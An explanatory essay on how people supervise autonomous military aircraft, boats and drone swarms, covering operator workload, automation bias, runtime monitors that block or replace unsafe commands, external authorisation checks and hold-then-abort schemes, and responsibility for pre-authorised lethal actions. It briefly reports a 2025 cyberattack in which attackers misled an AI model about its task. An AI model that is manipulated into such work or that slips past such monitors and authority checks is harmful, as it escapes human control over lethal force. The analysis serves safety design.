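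*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. *Impact of DOA on Human Performance* (Onnasch, 2013) notes that operators sometimes rely too much on automation because it worked properly for so long before its first failure. This fits the experiment by Rovira and others, described earlier, in which a wrong recommendation did more harm when it came from the more reliable aid.

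Complacency is difficult to study because good software rarely fails. Suppose one play in 200 goes wrong, and a participant calls 20 plays in a session. About nine in ten sessions will then contain no failure, and in those sessions participants who never check anything will score as well as those who check everything, or better, since they save time. Experimenters therefore have to insert failures to measure complacency. But if they insert one every half hour, participants learn to expect trouble and watch more closely than an operator who has seen nothing go wrong for months. Experiments with frequent failures therefore probably underestimate complacency.

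More explanation can help the operator, but it also takes attention. If each of twelve vehicles displayed one message a minute and each message took five seconds to read, the operator would have no time for anything else. The German planner's warning was useful because it appeared only when there was a conflict and told the pilot where to look.

### A hundred robots and one commander

A much larger experiment took place outdoors in November 2021, at a US Army training site at Fort Campbell. It was the last field exercise of OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA programme on robot swarms in cities. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports the workload of two people who took turns as "swarm commander" for one of the teams.

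The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that displayed a model of the mock city, and directed small drones and ground robots from a room with no view of them. According to Oregon State University, the commander selects a play and can make minor adjustments to it, like a quarterback. The commander might order a survey of a building, for example. The software could then pick suitable robots nearby, and each robot planned its own path. Drones could swap places when a battery ran low.

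Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Every five seconds, a program turned these measurements into a workload estimate between 0 and 100, and estimates of 60 or more counted as overload. Over twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, or about 3%, reached that level. The longest continuous overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds.

Overload varied widely between shifts, and four shifts had none. On 16 November, when important visitors came to watch, the team tried to launch all 91 of its real vehicles at once, and overload rose to 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes. Many robots blocked one another at the start. The commander would normally have waited for the robots to resolve this on their own, but with visitors watching, the commander began issuing orders to get them moving. After the visitors left, overload fell to 5% of the estimates.

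The longest spell came the next day, when the radio network kept failing and the commander was trying to issue orders that the system did not carry out. Later in the same shift, the team launched drones in gusty wind, and some began to fall. The commander was not receiving their positions and could not recall them until the data came back, about six minutes after launch. Another long spell came on the visitors' day, while the commander was working out which robots were still active and which needed new batteries.

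These episodes suggest that the number of robots was not the main problem, and the commanders said much the same afterwards. One found the prepared mission plans fairly easy to run, but felt "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to choose the robots. During some shifts the software mixed up real and virtual drones, so the commander had to pick out the virtual ones individually, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew standing near the real ones. How much attention a play saves depends on whether the operator can leave such details to the software.

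The 3% figure is uncertain. The team could not fit an eye tracker to the headset, so they did not measure visual workload, which one commander considered the largest part of the job. Instead, they used a fixed average from a model of one person supervising one drone. That value could not rise when a commander was searching a crowded scene, so the program may have missed some overload. It may also have reported overload that did not exist, because stress raised the commanders' heart rate and made their physical workload look higher than it was.

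The claim that one person can supervise 100 robots also needs qualification. On the visitors' day, the commander sent out 74 different real vehicles in the first 35 minutes. The total for the later part of the shift was 103, after the team had added 30 virtual vehicles, and they may not all have been moving at the same time. Other people changed batteries, watched for danger and told the commander which orders to give. Both commanders had worked on the project for four years, and Adams and colleagues did not compare them with newcomers or with people using a different interface.

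The targets were easy to recognise because they carried printed codes that a simple camera could read. Adams and colleagues expect that a system which had to identify real objects would make more mistakes and might give the commander more work.

In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson et al. (2022) used 16 real search missions to compare robot teams directed by an operator with teams that explored by themselves. When the robots explored by themselves, the operator had to let them continue even if they got stuck or headed for ground they were known to handle badly. The operator still had to confirm what they found, because working in unfamiliar surroundings meant accepting a high rate of false alarms. Robots can therefore take up an operator's time even when they need no help with moving.

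### How many drones per fighter pilot?

On 1 December 2026, Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the US Air Force's acquisition office, warned that a "massive cognitive load" is already overwhelming operators. He said of the plan to connect pilots with Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), "I think we risk drowning people in the data". Trevithick (2026) reports the speech in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* and adds that it is unclear how many CCAs the Air Force expects one person to manage. Past proposals range from three to eight drones for each crewed fighter.

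The experiments do not settle how many vehicles one operator can control. The German study is the closest match because its participants were fighter pilots directing armed drones, but the simulator flew the jet for them most of the time and the experiment included no deliberate software failures. The OFFSET commanders handled far more vehicles, but they were not flying an aircraft or under fire. The research does provide a way to calculate what each proposal requires of the software.

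Suppose again that flying and fighting take half of the pilot's time. The 70% limit on how busy an operator should be then leaves 20% for the drones. If each needs 20 seconds of attention at a time, the drones must be able to work alone for the following periods:

| Drones and how the pilot commands them | Share of the pilot's time for each drone or group | Time without attention |
|---|---|---|
| Three, one by one | 6.7% | 4 minutes 40 seconds |
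| Eight, one by one | 2.5% | 13 minutes |
| Eight, in two groups | 10% | 3 minutes |

Thirteen minutes is a long time in air combat, so controlling eight drones is hardly practical unless the pilot can command them in groups. The German pilots' team tasks show that grouping can save time, and the last line is based on the assumption that a group takes no longer to direct than a single drone. Grouping helps much less with the information coming back, because eight drones still collect eight sets of sensor data and somebody has to decide which parts the pilot needs to see.

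## Supervising a play in progress

After calling a play, the operator mostly watches for anything that looks wrong, but a play that is working well can also look wrong. Suppose the aircraft searching around the north fence breaks off its spiral and starts flying parallel lines from north to south. The operator can't tell from the map whether the low sun is dazzling its camera in other directions, which would make the new pattern better than the spiral, or the software has lost track of which ground it has searched.

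The operator can judge some changes in behaviour by the play's limits alone. If the play leaves the search pattern to the software, a new pattern is no evidence of a fault, but flying out of the 500-metre square is. When a change stays within the limits, the operator needs a reason for it, and preferably evidence that doesn't come from the software in question. On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) crashed shortly after take-off. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) traces the loss to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. An autopilot with such an error gives no warning, because its own figures show nothing wrong. The error can be found only by comparing those figures with others, such as the loading records.

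How suspicious the operator should be of a surprise depends on what share of surprises are faults. Suppose that in 1,000 plays the software surprises the operator 25 times, 20 times with a good solution and five times with a fault. The software is free of faults in 99.5% of plays, but a fifth of its surprises are faults. An operator who cancels every surprise loses 20 good solutions to stop five faults, which is worthwhile only if a fault does more than four times as much harm as a good solution does good. A fault does that much harm when an aircraft is flying close to a crewed fighter, but probably not when a single aircraft is searching an empty field.

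### A test pilot's case for expecting surprises

Greg Search, a US Air Force test pilot, was the first Air Force pilot to operate a CCA. In *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026), he argues that operators have to get used to behaviour that is both correct and unexpected.

A missile or an ordinary autopilot follows predefined rules, while the autonomy software in a CCA is meant to find workable solutions that its operator did not foresee. Search writes that if the Air Force won't allow the software to improvise, it should buy more remotely controlled drones or air-to-air missiles instead.

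Under current procedures, aircrews assume that unexpected behaviour is a malfunction and fix it, or follow a ranked list of limits. This works for software that follows fixed rules, because anything outside the rules must be an error. But under the stress of combat, operators who have learned to think this way will reject whatever they don't understand, including good solutions.

Search therefore calls for a manual for supervising autonomy software, whatever aircraft it flies. The manual would grade tasks by the software's measured reliability, because telling operators to expect the unexpected would be too vague. Intuition is a poor guide to that reliability because different tasks are difficult for people and for software. A pilot with 20 years of close air support in the F-16 might struggle to switch to stealth missions in the B-2. Software trained for close air support in a rectangular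 area might adapt more easily to a strike mission than to close air support in an area of another shape. Simulators could provide a "heatmap" of how reliably the software performs each task.

The grade would also depend on how much time the operator has. A pilot flying at maximum speed to intercept an enemy may have time to give only one command every five minutes, so Search would rate a task that needs frequent commands as riskier in that cockpit than at a ground station.

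An autonomy framework published in Air & Space Forces Magazine supports the claim that surprises will be common. At the top two of its five levels, the software chooses the order of its tasks and may skip some, and its behaviour is "logical, but not always predictable". An operator who sees an aircraft at these levels skip a task therefore cannot conclude that something has broken.

The flights reported in Search support the argument less well. The first time the software flew one of these aircraft, it had to hold a given altitude and speed and choose its turns to stay inside an area on the map. It made a turn that Search calls inappropriate. The software was then overridden and the aircraft was given a preplanned heading, to reduce the chance of another unexpected turn and a possible mid-air collision.

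The software surprised Search by making a mistake, and the traditional response was right. Search gives no example of a flight in which the software found something better than the pilot had expected. The claim that autonomy is valuable for its unforeseen solutions is plausible, but the article doesn't provide evidence for it. Search would reply that combat lacks the safeguards of a test, such as an expert on call.

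### The patrol area that loses a corner

Search's other example is a patrol in which one corner of the area becomes unavailable. A human pilot adjusts the route without much thought. The software has many new routes to choose from, and may cut the corner to cover more ground instead of following the boundary. Search writes that, under current guidance, correcting this would require a change at Air Force level or an amendment to the aircraft's manual, if anyone corrected it at all. With shared guidance, units could describe the behaviour in the same terms and pass an update to every fleet that uses the software.

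The example is difficult because cutting the corner can be either clever or forbidden. Suppose a square area with 40-kilometre sides loses a square with 10-kilometre sides from its north-east corner. An aircraft is flying east along the northern edge at 250 metres per second, about the speed of an airliner.

| Where the aircraft turns south-east | Distance saved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km before the closed corner | 11.7 km, or 47 seconds | It stays inside the area and just touches the tip of the closed square. |
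| At the edge of the closed corner | 5.9 km, or 23 seconds | It flies straight across the closed square. |

The two turns have the same angle and start 40 seconds apart. An operator who expects the aircraft to follow the boundary will find both surprising, and general trust or distrust of the software will not help the operator tell which one is permitted. That depends on exactly where the boundary is, which software can check faster than a person. Even the permitted shortcut may be unwelcome, since it leaves the strip next to the closed corner unpatrolled. If that strip matters, the operator has to include it in the play.

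### Shared expectations and short deadlines

A more basic objection to welcoming surprises is that plays work because everyone knows roughly what will happen. In American football, a receiver who invents a better route may not be where the quarterback throws the ball. The pilot of a crewed fighter likewise plans the next turn on the assumption that the drone will be where the play puts it, so a solution that suits the drone's own task can still harm the team.

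This limits where improvisation is useful but doesn't rule it out. The play can leave the route to the software while fixing the places and times that others rely on. The software can also display a new route before flying it, so that the operator doesn't have to infer the change from an unexpected turn. Search's manual could include both measures. Operators would then learn from the manual which surprises to accept, but most of that decision should be made when the play is designed.

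Judging surprises on their merits also takes time. Suppose the picture takes one second to reach the operator, who needs eight seconds to notice the strange turn and five to decide what to do, and the command takes another second to reach the aircraft. At 250 metres per second, the distance flown in those 15 seconds is

250 × 15 = 3,750 metres

Two aircraft flying straight at each other would close by 7.5 kilometres. Halving both radio link delays would save only 250 metres, while halving the time needed to notice the turn would save a kilometre. These figures apply only if the operator is free. The average wait of 35 seconds in the queue in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment would add almost nine kilometres.

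*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), recommends that US law require at least five seconds to pass before an autonomous system uses lethal force, so that a person can judge the machine's recommendation. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to certain kinds of time-critical defence. ARI regards human judgement as presumptively unreliable in many situations when less time is available. This supports setting a minimum but doesn't show that five seconds are enough, and they would be too few for the operator above, who takes eight seconds to notice that anything has happened.

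An operator with 15 seconds to make a decision has no time to consult a heatmap, so the measurements have to be turned into rules before the flight. A computer can then apply those rules many times a second. For example, if the software has proved reliable at patrols but poor at keeping its distance from other aircraft, the rule might be not to intervene in an unexpected turn as long as the aircraft stays at least five kilometres from all others.

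### How a runtime monitor works

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out over the Arizona desert in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The student's instructor, watching from another jet, ordered a recovery by radio three times, but the student could not hear. An automatic system on board then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the incident to introduce runtime monitors, which can block or replace a vehicle's actions.

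The main controller, which may be a person or a complex program, proposes a command. The monitor predicts what the vehicle will do if it follows the command, compares the prediction with the limits, and either lets the command through or intervenes. A simple example of a limit is a geofence, a boundary that the aircraft must not cross.

Checking whether the aircraft is inside the fence is not enough, because an aircraft at 250 metres per second cannot turn on the spot. In a level turn its path has a radius of

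radius = speed² / (9.81 × tangent of the bank angle)

With the wings banked at 60 degrees, the turn radius is about 3.7 kilometres. If the aircraft needs two seconds to roll into the turn, it flies another 500 metres. An aircraft heading straight for the fence must therefore begin to turn at least 4.2 kilometres before it. Suppose the autonomy software now proposes to fly straight for one more second.

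| Step | 5 km from the fence | 4.3 km from the fence |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next position | 4.75 km from the fence | 4.05 km from the fence |
| Compare it with the room needed to turn | There is enough room | There is not enough room |
| Decide | Allow the command | Refuse it and start the backup turn now |

At 4.3 kilometres the aircraft has broken no rule, but if it flies on for another second it will be unable to avoid breaking one. Hobbs and colleagues make the same distinction with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which is unsafe even though it hasn't hit the wall. In their formation example, a drone must stay at least 30 metres from its leader. A drone 31 metres away meets this requirement, but if it is closing too fast to turn, climb or descend in time, it can no longer avoid breaking the requirement.

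Sometimes the monitor only needs to block a command, such as one to point a camera at a forbidden building. But if it stops an aircraft from flying straight on, it must also supply another manoeuvre, and this backup should be simple. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 runs a complex flight controller alongside a second one that uses the control laws of the older 747. The second controller keeps the aircraft within the range of flight in which the earlier, simpler design works.

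The separation also saves work. Engineers have to verify the monitor and the backup, but they don't have to understand every decision the autonomy software makes or repeat the verification whenever that software changes. This suits the Air Force's plan to use interchangeable mission software in its CCAs. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the autonomy software, even with a monitor.

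### Gentle interventions

A monitor that switches abruptly to its backup may end a mission that a small correction could have saved. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a monitor that takes over gradually. It repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began its backup manoeuvre at that moment, and calculates how close this would bring it to a limit. It then mixes two commands:

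command flown = (1 − λ) × command proposed + λ × backup command

λ is 0 far from any limit, where the pilot or the software has full control, and 1 at the limit, where the backup has full control. If λ is one half and the pilot commands a bank of 20 degrees to the left while the backup commands 60 degrees to the right, the aircraft banks 20 degrees to the right.

Singletary and colleagues tested such a monitor on the VISTA, a modified F-16, in 14 scenarios over five flights at Edwards Air Force Base. The limits included a geofence, minimum and maximum altitudes, and the force of turns. A human pilot flew the aircraft and in some tests deliberately tried to break the limits, but the monitor enforced them every time. The tests are good evidence that such a monitor works on a real jet when the limits are well defined. The pilot stood in for autonomy software, which could fail in other ways,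 though the monitor handles commands the same way whatever their source.

A gradual takeover may also surprise a remote operator. In the example, the aircraft flies neither what the software proposed nor the full backup manoeuvre. An operator who doesn't know that the monitor is active may mistake this for a fault and send a correction that makes things worse. The display should therefore show when the monitor changes a command and which limit caused the change.

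Some designers want to apply the same kind of check to rules that are not about movement. *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026), from the British company BAE Systems, proposes a layer of fixed rules above the planning software. This layer would check every proposed action against geofences, safety policies, human authorisation and the rules of engagement. In its example, a team of drones finds a target, works out a route and chooses the aircraft for the strike, then stops because a person must make the next decision.

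The article presents a concept from a company that sells such systems, and it gives no test results. Some of the rules it lists are much easier for software to check than others. A program can compare a position with a geofence or look for a valid authorisation. The rules of engagement are harder to check. Even if a program can apply a fixed rule about bystanders, it relies on a sensor to count them, so it can apply the rule correctly and still get the wrong answer if the count is wrong.

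### Good corrections and bad ones

Overriding the software can also discard the part of it that works. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compares two monitors for small drones that have learned to avoid one another. Because the drones' satellite navigation was unreliable, both monitors calculated how bad the true situation might be. One used the result to correct the drones' actions, while the other used it to give the drones a corrected picture of their surroundings and let them choose how to act.

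Correcting the actions did not measurably improve safety, while correcting the picture reduced near collisions by 90%. The paper's explanation is that the drones had learned to resolve conflicts over several steps. A monitor that checks only one step ahead may block the first move of a sequence that would have resolved the conflict, just as an operator may cancel a good solution because its first turn looks odd.

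The finding applies to software that has already learned to behave safely. Relying on a corrected picture alone would be risky if the software might not act on it. A designer can use both methods, with a corrected picture for ordinary conflicts and a hard limit that applies at the last moment when a backup would still work.

A monitor may also approve every step of a mission that is going wrong. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that most monitors for self-driving cars check for local dangers, such as a collision or leaving the road. It proposes also checking whether a command leaves the rest of the mission possible, given the remaining checkpoints and budget. Suppose a drone may use up to 5% of its fuel on any one detour, and it makes six detours at 4% each. Each detour passes the check, but together they use 24% of the fuel, which may leave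 too little to get home. A monitor that adds up the detours would stop the drone in time.

### An authority check outside the AI system

Burak Oktenli, who studies how people can govern the authority of autonomous systems, extended this worry from safety to command in a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. US policy calls for human judgement over the use of force, but Oktenli points out that the policy cannot by itself make a machine wait for that judgement.

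Oktenli's first reason is that review can come too late. If the software acts by default while a person watches, any action it completes before the person can intervene happens without real authority, and the commander is left with the consequences of a decision that no commander made. In the example above, this applies to everything the aircraft does in the first 15 seconds of a surprise.

Harm can also come from a sequence of steps that are each permitted. Oktenli describes autonomous operations as long chains of small actions, such as moving to a place, scanning it and opening something. Suppose each of five uncrewed boats is allowed to come within 200 metres of a fishing vessel. If all five do so from different sides, they surround the vessel even though each keeps to its limit, and the crew may reasonably regard that as a threat.

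Safeguards built into an AI system are subject to the same errors as the system. Oktenli cites a cyberattack on roughly 30 organisations, disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers misled an AI model about the purpose of its work. The binding check should therefore be outside the model, at the point where a decision becomes an action, preferably in hardware that the model doesn't control. Safeguards within the model would remain as a first layer.

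This argument best supports placing the check outside the model. A separate mechanism that requires a valid authorisation before a weapon can fire doesn't depend on the model's understanding of its task. But an external check can still miss steps that are acceptable individually and harmful together. If it examines one boat at a time, it will approve all five. It has to track their combined effect, which is harder for intimidation than for fuel use, and someone must have thought to forbid surrounding a vessel.

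Oktenli would also give the software less authority when the stakes are higher. Software might reposition a drone or collect more sensor data by itself, while a strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need a person's explicit approval. The software would also hand decisions to a person when its inputs appear less reliable. For each proposed action, the software would then act, pass the decision to a person, hold or abort.

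### Hold, then abort

For high-stakes actions, Oktenli proposes a time-limited hold. The software prepares the action, proceeds if authorisation arrives in time, and aborts if it does not. This is management by consent with a deadline, the reverse of the countdown on the uncrewed boats described earlier.

The hold has to last long enough for the operator to turn to the vehicle. Suppose this again takes 35 seconds on average, with waits varying randomly as in the earlier queueing calculation. A 15-second hold would then expire before the operator looked in about two cases out of three. For the operator to look in time in nine cases out of ten, the hold would have to last about 81 seconds. In that time, a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second travels about 800 metres, so the software must also check that the target and its surroundings still match what the operator is approving.

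A short hold therefore prevents unauthorised strikes but also loses many opportunities. As in the earlier comparison of consent and exception, that is usually the right trade-off for a weapon. Most other actions need no hold, and Oktenli does not want to slow the software down to human speed throughout. If a vehicle turns unexpectedly during a search, it can continue the turn while the operator finds out why.

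The question is becoming practical for CCAs. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that a YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 missile from its internal weapons bay at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. Search expects autonomy software to control such aircraft from engine start to the return to base one day, but without the authority to choose targets or use weapons. Weapon release is therefore a natural place for a hold.

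Oktenli's *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap* describes a system that reduces a vehicle's authority as its sensors become less trustworthy. In 350 simulated runs, 3.4% of its actions were unsafe, compared with 18.7% for a system that switches to a simple backup and 42.3% for one with a single threshold. Oktenli proposes 75 runs with a small ground robot to see whether the result holds on real hardware. Those runs would count an action as unsafe if it exceeded the speed or turn rate allowed at the robot's current level of authority. They would therefore test whether the robot obeys the scheme, which is necessary, but not whether the scheme prevents harm.

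The motors switch off at the lowest of the system's four levels. This is a sensible last resort for a small ground robot, but an aircraft would crash.

### When stopping is dangerous

"When in doubt, stop" is usually the safest rule for autonomy software controlling a weapon that has not yet fired. But aborting an action is different from halting a vehicle. An aircraft that aborts an attack still has to fly somewhere, and a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air.

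In one hypothetical case, a drone flies 60 metres ahead of another aircraft in formation, with a minimum separation of 30 metres. The drone's software becomes uncertain and slows it by two metres per second every second. If the aircraft behind keeps its speed, the gap shrinks to 30 metres after 5.5 seconds and closes completely after 7.7. An operator who needs 15 seconds to respond would be too late to prevent either. It would have been better for the drone to hold its speed and heading, then leave the formation in a direction agreed beforehand.

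The directions agreed for leaving a formation must not conflict. If the left-hand drone of a pair leaves to the right, it crosses its neighbour's path. A monitor that checks each drone separately could approve that manoeuvre if it assumes the neighbour will move away. The play should therefore specify how each drone leaves the formation as well as how it joins.

If an uncrewed boat stops whenever a doubt arises about its mission, it may stop in the path of a ship. Suppose the boat is in the middle of a shipping lane, 600 metres from the edge, and a cargo ship two kilometres away is approaching at 10 metres per second. If the boat stops, the ship will reach it in 200 seconds, and a large ship can need more than two kilometres to stop. If the boat heads for the edge of the lane at five metres per second, it will be out of the ship's way after 120 seconds and can stop there.

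Whether continuing is better depends on what is in doubt. Leaving the lane makes sense if it is unclear whether the boat should still be following its target. It makes much less sense if the boat's own position is uncertain, because the boat might steer into the traffic it is trying to avoid. In that case, it may have to slow down, warn nearby ships by radio and call the operator.

| Situation | What stopping does | Better first response | When this is wrong |
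|---|---|---|---|
| A small drone hovers near the fence | Gives the operator time | Hover, then land | The battery is nearly empty or people are underneath |
| An aircraft flies in close formation | Endangers the aircraft behind it | Hold speed and heading, then leave in the agreed direction | It has lost track of its neighbours |
| A boat crosses a shipping lane | Puts an obstacle in front of ships | Continue to the edge and stop there | It does not know its position or cannot steer |
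| A weapon is ready to fire | Prevents an irreversible mistake | Hold fire | It is the only defence against an incoming missile |

Like lost-link procedures, these responses must be loaded on the vehicle before the play begins, because it may need them before the operator can answer. The right response also changes during the mission. Before the boat enters the lane it should stop, once it is well inside it should continue, and on the far side it should again stop.

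An operator controlling both a boat and an aircraft could press the same "Stop" button for each and get very different results. The button should show what pressing it would make the selected vehicle do at that moment, such as "Leave formation to the left and climb 300 metres" or "Continue to the edge of the lane, then stop".

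## Who answers for an action approved beforehand

When an uncrewed boat continues to the edge of a shipping lane before stopping, it is following a decision that somebody made before it left port. If it hits a fishing boat on the way, somebody has to answer for the collision, even though the person who made the decision may be asleep and the operator on duty may never have read it.

A person can owe others an explanation of what happened without deserving blame for it. In August 2009, Ray Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers through a long firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts suggested that enemy fighters were closing in, the platoon's snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised the team to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls immediately telling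 the commander that it had been "my decision and my responsibility". Many people would not blame a platoon leader for trusting reports that all agreed, but it was clear that Ramos owed the explanation. When an action has been approved beforehand, it can be difficult to tell who owes one.

### From the approval to the action

Defenders of pre-authorisation can argue that responsibility carries over from the approval to the action if three things are true:

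1. A person knowingly authorised a range of actions that included this one.
2. That person could foresee the likely effects.
3. When the software acted, the conditions matched those the person had approved.

The argument works well for simple machines. A farmer who sets a gas gun to fire at dawn and scare birds answers for the noise, even if asleep when it goes off. Each of the argument's premises can fail when the machine is an unmanned vehicle.

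A signature is weak evidence that somebody knowingly authorised anything. Devitt (2023) argues in *Meaningful Human Command* that a commander who receives only the facts that suit somebody else's agenda has not decided freely enough to be morally responsible. An operator who inherits 40 permissions at the start of a shift and presses "Accept all" has authorised every one of them but could probably describe only a few. Operators have an excuse if others deceived them, but an operator who had time to read a permission and didn't bother was already at fault when approving it.

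Whether a person can foresee an injury depends on how many missions they are deciding about. Suppose a search flight injures a bystander once in 10,000 flights. An operator who permits three flights tonight can reasonably expect nobody to be hurt. At three flights every night, the base makes 1,095 flights a year, with about a 10% chance of at least one injury. Fifty such bases would average between five and six injuries a year. The night's log names only the operator, but the official who approves the permission for all 50 bases can foresee injuries that no single operator would expect.

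The third premise fails when the situation changes after the approval. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which aerial reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. Letting the swarm hunt for individual tanks would arguably break the link to the commander's judgement, and it is unclear whether the commander would answer for any resulting unlawful attack.

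At 40 kilometres per hour, a tank could by then be 13 kilometres away, anywhere in a circle of more than 500 square kilometres that may also contain other tanks and farm vehicles. Whatever the answer about the later attack, the commander has to explain why the swarm set off without instructions for this case, since tanks foreseeably scatter when they expect an attack.

An action's written conditions can also all be met when the reason for permitting it no longer applies, as when guards on patrol set off the fence sensor in the earlier example. The person who wrote the conditions answers for leaving out such a case if a careful person would have thought of it, and a guard patrol is easy to foresee.

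### Advance control directives

S. Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposed the advance control directive, in which commanders decide before deployment what an autonomous system may do later. Such a directive would help to make the first two premises true. It resembles a working agreement, but its main purpose is to keep people morally and legally responsible for what the system does.

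Devitt considers systems that people cannot supervise well in real time because there are too many of them, they act too fast or they do almost nothing for weeks. Devitt's remedy is to think beforehand, using simulations run at a speed a person can follow. A two-second exchange between a missile and a ship's defences lasts 200 seconds when simulated at a hundredth of its speed, and a submersible's 30-day patrol takes 43 minutes when simulated a thousand times faster. For a swarm, engineers could run many simulations at full speed and show the commander how the results vary.

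The document comes at the end of a process that Devitt calls "advance control planning". Commanders first use the system in simulations, exercises and trials until they are confident that it can identify legitimate targets. They need to know its plays and the conditions under which it halts, and be able to reason about probabilities. They also have to consider what the system will leave undone. Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel should help a stranded boat if doing so would reveal its position. If the directive doesn't cover this case, the vessel will probably pass the boat without helping.

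The model is the advance care directive, which came into use in the 1970s and lets patients set out which treatments, such as tube feeding or resuscitation, they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves. Doctors and relatives act on it later, and the patient may die as a result. A directive carries more legal weight if the patient had sustained conversations with medical experts than if they had only one. By the same reasoning, a commander's signed approval should carry more weight after weeks of simulation than after a briefing.

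Devitt acknowledges that advance care directives have a poor record. They have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but much of the evidence does not link them to the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition changes quickly near the end of life, and earlier conversations rarely cover the combination of illnesses and treatments that arises. Devitt tells militaries to take this record seriously but hopes that machines will be easier to plan for, because designers can limit what they do and a machine cannot change its mind about the agreement.

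Limiting the machine's functions should help, but its inability to depart from its instructions may make matters worse. Much of the trouble with advance directives in hospitals comes from situations that differ from those in the document. A doctor who notices the difference can stop and talk to the family, whereas the software will carry out the directive anyway unless somebody has given it a way to detect that the directive no longer fits.

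The two kinds of directive also differ morally. A patient's directive has authority because nobody else has a better claim to decide about the patient's body, whereas a commander decides about other people, including bystanders who have agreed to nothing. Devitt answers a related complaint, that commanders put themselves at no risk by signing. They do risk legal responsibility and "moral injury", the psychological harm that can follow from causing or taking part in something one believes to be wrong. These risks give commanders a reason to be careful, but they don't explain what entitles commanders to decide about others.

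A better reply is that military authority has never depended on the consent of the people it affects. An officer who orders an attack in person also decides about strangers, using authority that comes from the state and is limited by law. The medical directive is needed only as evidence that an officer can validly exercise this authority some time before the attack, and it supports that narrower claim.

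Care directives and control directives still differ, because a relative can speak for the patient when a care directive doesn't fit the situation, but nobody in the planning room speaks for the bystander. The software should therefore not attack if it is unclear whether a control directive covers the attack, even if the commander would probably have approved.

### From the writer of the play to the supervisor

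Several people have made decisions about a vehicle by the time it moves. The table lists their roles separately, although one person may hold more than one.

| Person | Decides | Answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Writer of the play | The goal, the limits and the defaults | Foreseeable cases that the limits leave out |
| Tester | Which conditions to try and what to report | Important conditions left untried and warnings not passed on |
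| Approver | Which units may use the play or permission, and where | Known risks, including those that become visible only over many missions |
| Caller, or the person who grants the permission | Whether it suits tonight's situation | Using it where that person knew, or should have known, that it did not fit |
| Supervisor | Whether to stop it | Ignoring a warning that left enough time to act |

Two people can each be fully responsible for the same failure. If both must check a valve and neither does, each has failed completely. A mistake by either the operator or the tester therefore doesn't clear the other of responsibility.

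Each person's responsibility depends on what the others passed on. Suppose a tester finds that a drone's camera misses people in heavy rain and reports this on page 80 of a document that operators never receive. The tester has done part of the job. The approver, who did receive the document, should have turned the finding into a limit or a warning on the operator's screen. An operator who sends the drone into heavy rain has a good excuse if they didn't know about the problem, but not if they dismissed a warning about it.

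The same finding can also apply to the play's writer, who could forbid its use in heavy rain. Such a restriction is usually the best solution because it doesn't depend on a busy operator's memory.

### The responsibility gap

Some critics argue that an autonomous system can cause harm for which nobody is responsible, a problem known as the "responsibility gap". They reason that the operator did not choose the particular action, the engineers did not foresee it, and a machine cannot take the blame.

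Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian region of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a gas station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. The drone had no link to its operators in flight, and they had selected "a target category, not a victim". International criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks prosecutors are unlikely to charge a commander whose system kills unforeseeably while out of contact.

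The case is better evidence of a gap in criminal law than of a gap in moral responsibility. Anyone who sends an explosive drone to a gas station can foresee that people may be nearby. To be morally responsible, the operators did not need to know who those people were, just as someone who drops bricks from a bridge does not need to know who is driving underneath. Proving that the operators intended the deaths is much harder.

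About two years earlier, a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers in an attack near Bakhmut. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of such a launch that "we know everything will be dead" in the selected area. A person who expects that result can hardly claim to be surprised by the software's choice of target.

Other lawyers hold that existing law is enough because whoever deploys a weapon remains responsible for the consequences and for the precautions taken. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes this position and rejects it. The reasoning works for careless commanders, but less well when the commander was careful and the software did something that reasonable testing would not have revealed.

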